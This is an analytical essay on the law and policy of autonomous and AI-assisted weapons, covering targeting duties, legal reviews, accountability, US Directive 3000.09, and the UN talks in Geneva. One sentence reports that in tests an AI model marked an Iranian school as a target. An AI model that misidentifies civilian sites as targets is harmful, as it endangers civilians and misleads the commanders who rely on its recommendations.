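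Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

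None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. At the hypothetical air base, a flagged track is hostile only about 32% of the time. The drone can send a picture in 60 seconds, and launcher A can't reach the object for 80 seconds. Looking first has almost no downside, so firing without looking would be very hard to defend. If a missile were 20 seconds away, a further check might not be feasible, and the law doesn't require checks that aren't feasible.

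When the system only recommends a shot, the officer who approves it has to meet these duties. He may rely on the computer much as he would on a lookout's report, unless he has reason to doubt it. If he sees only a label on the screen and has ten seconds to decide, he may have done all he could, but the commander who arranged the work that way may have failed to do the same.

When a system commands weapons automatically, no person considers each shot, so people have to make the legal judgments before switching on automatic fire. The commander needs good grounds to expect that the tracks meeting the conditions for firing will be military targets in that place and on that day. The duty to call off a mistaken attack continues while the system is on, so the crew needs either a way to stop it or a permission to fire so narrow that new facts are unlikely to matter.

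Proportionality is the hardest duty to settle in advance. If falling wreckage might kill two people in a town, that risk may be acceptable to stop a bomber headed for a crowded barracks but excessive to stop a small reconnaissance drone. A single limit on civilian harm would be wrong for one of them. The commander could set a different limit for each type of target, or require human approval before the system takes any shot over the town.

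On land, the attacker usually chooses when to strike, so it can hardly claim that it lacked time to check its targets. If software proposes 200 targets a day and analysts can properly check only 40, the duty to verify suggests attacking no more than 40.

The duties apply mainly to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence. Sending a drone to take a picture is not an attack, and jamming a radar usually isn't either. Jamming might be an attack if it predictably crashes a drone into a crowd. So the law restricts automating reconnaissance and most countermeasures far less than it restricts automating firing.

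### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A launcher with an automatic mode clearly needs a legal review. It is less clear whether software that only suggests targets needs one. The software isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but a force that routinely attacks what it suggests has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. Few states publish their reviews, so it is hard to tell how they treat such software. Lawyers reviewing it would need to learn how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and under what conditions. They would need to check again after an update, since a retrained classifier may fail in new ways.

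The Pentagon is trying to speed up its reviews through a memorandum on counter-drone systems, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

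Ten days is probably enough to review a jammer much like one the lawyers have already approved, but it seems short for a new classifier that labels aircraft as hostile. Officials must also explain any refusal in writing, which may make approval the easier choice. But delay is risky too, because drones may kill people at a base that is waiting for a working defence.

### Who answers for an unlawful shot

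A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a sailor or a computer fires the weapon. This is the simplest form of responsibility, and it can lead to compensation without a finding of guilt. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting liability.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Destroying an airliner through an honest, reasonable mistake isn't a war crime.

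| | If the system recommended the shot | If the system commanded it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | May be guilty if he approved the shot knowing that the aircraft was civilian | May have made no decision about this aircraft, unless he saw the mistake and chose not to stop it |
| Commander | May be guilty of ordering the crime, or of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates | May be guilty if he switched on automatic fire knowing that it would hit civilians |
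| Engineer | Guilty only in rare cases, such as deliberately helping to commit the crime | Much the same |
| State | Responsible | Responsible |

Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. That rule doesn't fit machines well, because a machine is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon did, a problem now often called the responsibility gap.

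Part of this gap in accountability exists without automation. People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, and the American inquiry still found no negligence. The victims' families also sued the companies that built the Aegis system, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law shields the government and its suppliers from such claims over combat. Automation widens the gap by spreading one decision across many people and several years.

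Error rates make it harder to say what a commander knew. Suppose testers tell him that automatic fire hits the wrong aircraft once in 100 shots. He can expect any single shot to be correct, but over 300 shots the chance of at least one wrong hit is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, so he knows that his decision will probably kill somebody harmless. This doesn't make him a criminal, because every weapon sometimes misses or hits the wrong thing, and his legal duty is to take feasible precautions. At some error rate, using the system at all would surely be reckless, but no court has said what that rate is.

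The opposite danger is blaming someone who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Blaming the operator is fair only if he had the time and information to catch the mistake.

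### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It was originally meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The causes of failure it lists include human error, software faults, lost communications and enemy hacking. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and said its core had not changed, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to make such weapons easier to bring into service.

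The central requirement of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats said that the appropriate level varies with the situation, and that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. A commander who turns on a ship's automatic defences before a missile attack can therefore have exercised enough judgment about every shot that follows.

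The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, although an official told NOTUS that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that a human has always been in the loop. The directive defines and permits weapons that engage targets without further human intervention, and regulates them through testing, training and senior approval.

Approval comes in two stages, one before formal development and one before fielding. A changed weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. An ordinary weapon that engineers have made autonomous also needs approval. However, Breaking Defense reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on any particular weapon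 (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

The directive would probably treat four arrangements at the air base as follows.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Separate software suggests targets to an officer, who telephones the launcher | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive |
| The launcher's own computer suggests targets, and the operator selects one | A semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but usually no senior review |
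| The launcher fires by itself at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | An autonomous weapon, but exempt from senior review as a local defence |
| Software selects and strikes launchers across the border by itself | An autonomous weapon that needs both reviews |

The exemption for local defence suits very fast or very large attacks, but the same launcher can also fire at a lone aircraft four minutes away. Its automatic mode might qualify for the exemption because it was built to stop fast or large attacks, and a crew might then leave it on even when there is plenty of time for a human to decide.

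The first row matters most for targeting on land. Software that finds, ranks and matches targets can fall outside the directive because it isn't a weapon and a human makes the final selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Mande, argues that the Pentagon still thinks of autonomous weapons as drones and munitions, although the software that commands them now makes the more important choices. It proposes extending the definition to any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

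Their change would close a loophole for software that gives orders, but it wouldn't cover software that only makes recommendations. A system like Maven would still fall outside the definition as long as someone had to press "accept", however little that person checked. Covering it would take a separate rule for decision-support systems, with requirements on matters such as the age of the data and the evidence shown to the officer. Senator Ruben Gallego seems to have had this problem in mind when he asked Hegseth, in a letter on 12 June 2026, how the next version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" as well as by weapons (Gallego 2026).

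### A new doctrine and an overdue revision

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive's cautious language. Its new chapter on the future of targeting envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document. The doctrine warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

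But other passages in the doctrine warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, but it makes the reply a poor guide to that future. The reply also doesn't specify which decisions are critical. If switching on a battery's automatic mode counts as critical but each later shot does not, the reply would be true even if the battery then fired 50 missiles by itself.

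In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it.

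No revised directive appeared to be public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is therefore still the best public guide to American policy, but it may no longer be in force.

Gallego warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such incidents to turn host countries against American bases. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should put into law the human role in decisions to use force.

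A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's reviews into law and require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, as Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would set up a central register of failures and near misses, which would help with the shortage of evidence about cases that never lead to an inquiry. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

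The Senate's list specifies what the machine must allow a person to do, but it doesn't require the person to do anything. A battery could have a working stop button and a full set of records even if its operator never had time to use either.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their software. Anthropic supplied its Claude language models for use on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. Its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove its limits, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

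Anthropic's argument on weapons was largely about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was not yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force. In later tests, Anthropic's own model marked an Iranian school as a target, which supports Amodei's claim.

The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument, which is that elected governments, not suppliers, are supposed to decide how a country fights, and that a commander can't depend on software its maker might restrict during a battle. The June memorandum accordingly orders agencies to make sure no company can disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National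 security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit government use.

Limits written into a contract and switches that let the maker turn a system off are partly separate issues. If the contract states a limit before the sale, the base can buy something else, but a maker that turns the system off during an attack could get people killed. The government could forbid the switch and still accept the limit.

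The scope of "any lawful use" also depends on what the law forbids. The law of war requires feasible precautions but doesn't ban autonomous weapons as such, and the directive permits them with approval. Anthropic asked for a stricter rule than either. Even if a company wins such a dispute, its rule applies only to its own product, and the Pentagon can use a competitor's instead.

### Britain, China and Russia

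*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand, without supervising it in real time. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react.

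China uses a much narrower definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including the absence of human control throughout the whole process, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once started, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. A battery with a stop button would fall outside this definition, even if its operators never had time to use it. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons with such features and regulating the rest. It can therefore support a ban that would affect almost no weapons in service.

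Russia has argued in its papers for the talks that existing law is sufficient, and it opposes both a new treaty and a moratorium. It accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to choose how. It says direct control is not the only option, and that limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time could serve instead. In practice these limits are close to the ones Britain has in mind. The real disagreement is over whether anyone outside a country should be able to judge if its limits are adequate.

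### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The convention's 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement that most want.

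In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a final report containing what Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as "elements for an instrument", which negotiators could use as a starting point. The group's 2025 working draft gives an idea of the approach, but not the final wording. It called for a ban on weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of war, and for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over others, supported by limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their operation. The draft covered weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so software that only makes recommendations would again fall outside it.

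A review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. The conference's president told reporters that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and A News reports that a binding protocol is still possible.

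The decision places no new duty on weapon operators. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called it a "significant achievement". She has a point, since the members had not previously agreed to draft an international instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was also right to call the mandate "watered-down".

States that want a treaty argue that general law is too vague for machines that act in seconds, and that rules will be much harder to agree on once armies depend on these weapons. They also think a treaty would clarify who is responsible for an unlawful attack. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

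The United States has long argued that the law of war already applies, that states should first improve their own reviews and training, and that autonomy may protect civilians by making weapons more precise. It has promoted voluntary commitments rather than a ban. Its case is stronger on air defence, where a ban could leave ships unable to stop a mass attack, than on national reviews, because the Pentagon won't say which weapons it has reviewed. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement to hold UN talks.

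The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, and to situations where no civilians are present. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles on the open sea would probably meet these limits. An automatic battery beside a runway shared with airliners would meet them only if its operators closed the airspace or required human approval again.

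The supporters could also write a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. That would be quicker, but it wouldn't bind the countries with the most advanced systems. The landmine treaty did discourage some countries that never joined from using mines, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. A ban on automatic defences might come under the same pressure in a war.

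### Three wordings at one battery

Much of the argument in Geneva is about three phrases, none of which has an agreed definition. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", the United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and "context-appropriate" appears in both the British policy and the UN group's draft. Two situations illustrate what each would probably require of the operator of launcher A.

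| Wording | One unknown aircraft, four minutes away | Twenty missiles, arriving within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Examine this aircraft, using more than the computer's label, and then decide | Strictly read, approve every shot; more loosely read, supervise a tightly limited automatic mode and be able to stop it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Follow the procedure that commanders have chosen, which may allow automatic fire | Switch on the automatic mode as trained, then watch |
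| Context-appropriate involvement (Britain) | Probably decide personally, because there is time | Possibly nothing for each shot, if others have set suitable limits |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control (UN draft) | Judge whether the aircraft is a lawful target and be able to stop the shot | Keep the automatic mode within set limits of time, area and target |

The wordings have nearly the same implications for the missiles, except that a strict reading of "meaningful human control" might leave the base undefended. Even the campaigners who use that phrase have accepted systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx.

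The "meaningful" and "appropriate" standards differ much more for the lone aircraft, where a mistake is more likely to kill airline passengers. "Meaningful" would require the operator to understand what he was approving. Under "appropriate", his superiors decide what is required, and they might reasonably demand a phone call to air traffic control or might allow automatic fire. Under the British wording, they should fit the human role to the situation, but there is no guidance on what to do if they would rather save time.

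A person can also exercise "judgment" without having "control", or the reverse. A commander who activates a rule in the morning has used judgment, but he has no control if the radio link then fails. An operator with a stop button has some control, but little basis for judgment if he sees only a red symbol. The UN draft would require both, which is an improvement if the final instrument keeps that requirement.

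All three could still permit an operator who spends two seconds on each track. A more useful rule for this battery might forbid automatic fire at anything more than two minutes away and flying no faster than an airliner, and require the operator to check the flight schedule before firing. An inspector could test whether the crew had obeyed it. A treaty could hardly include such numbers, since they would differ from one weapon to the next and an attacker could use them to plan an approach. But it could require each state to write them down, test its crews against them and investigate when a crew breaks them.
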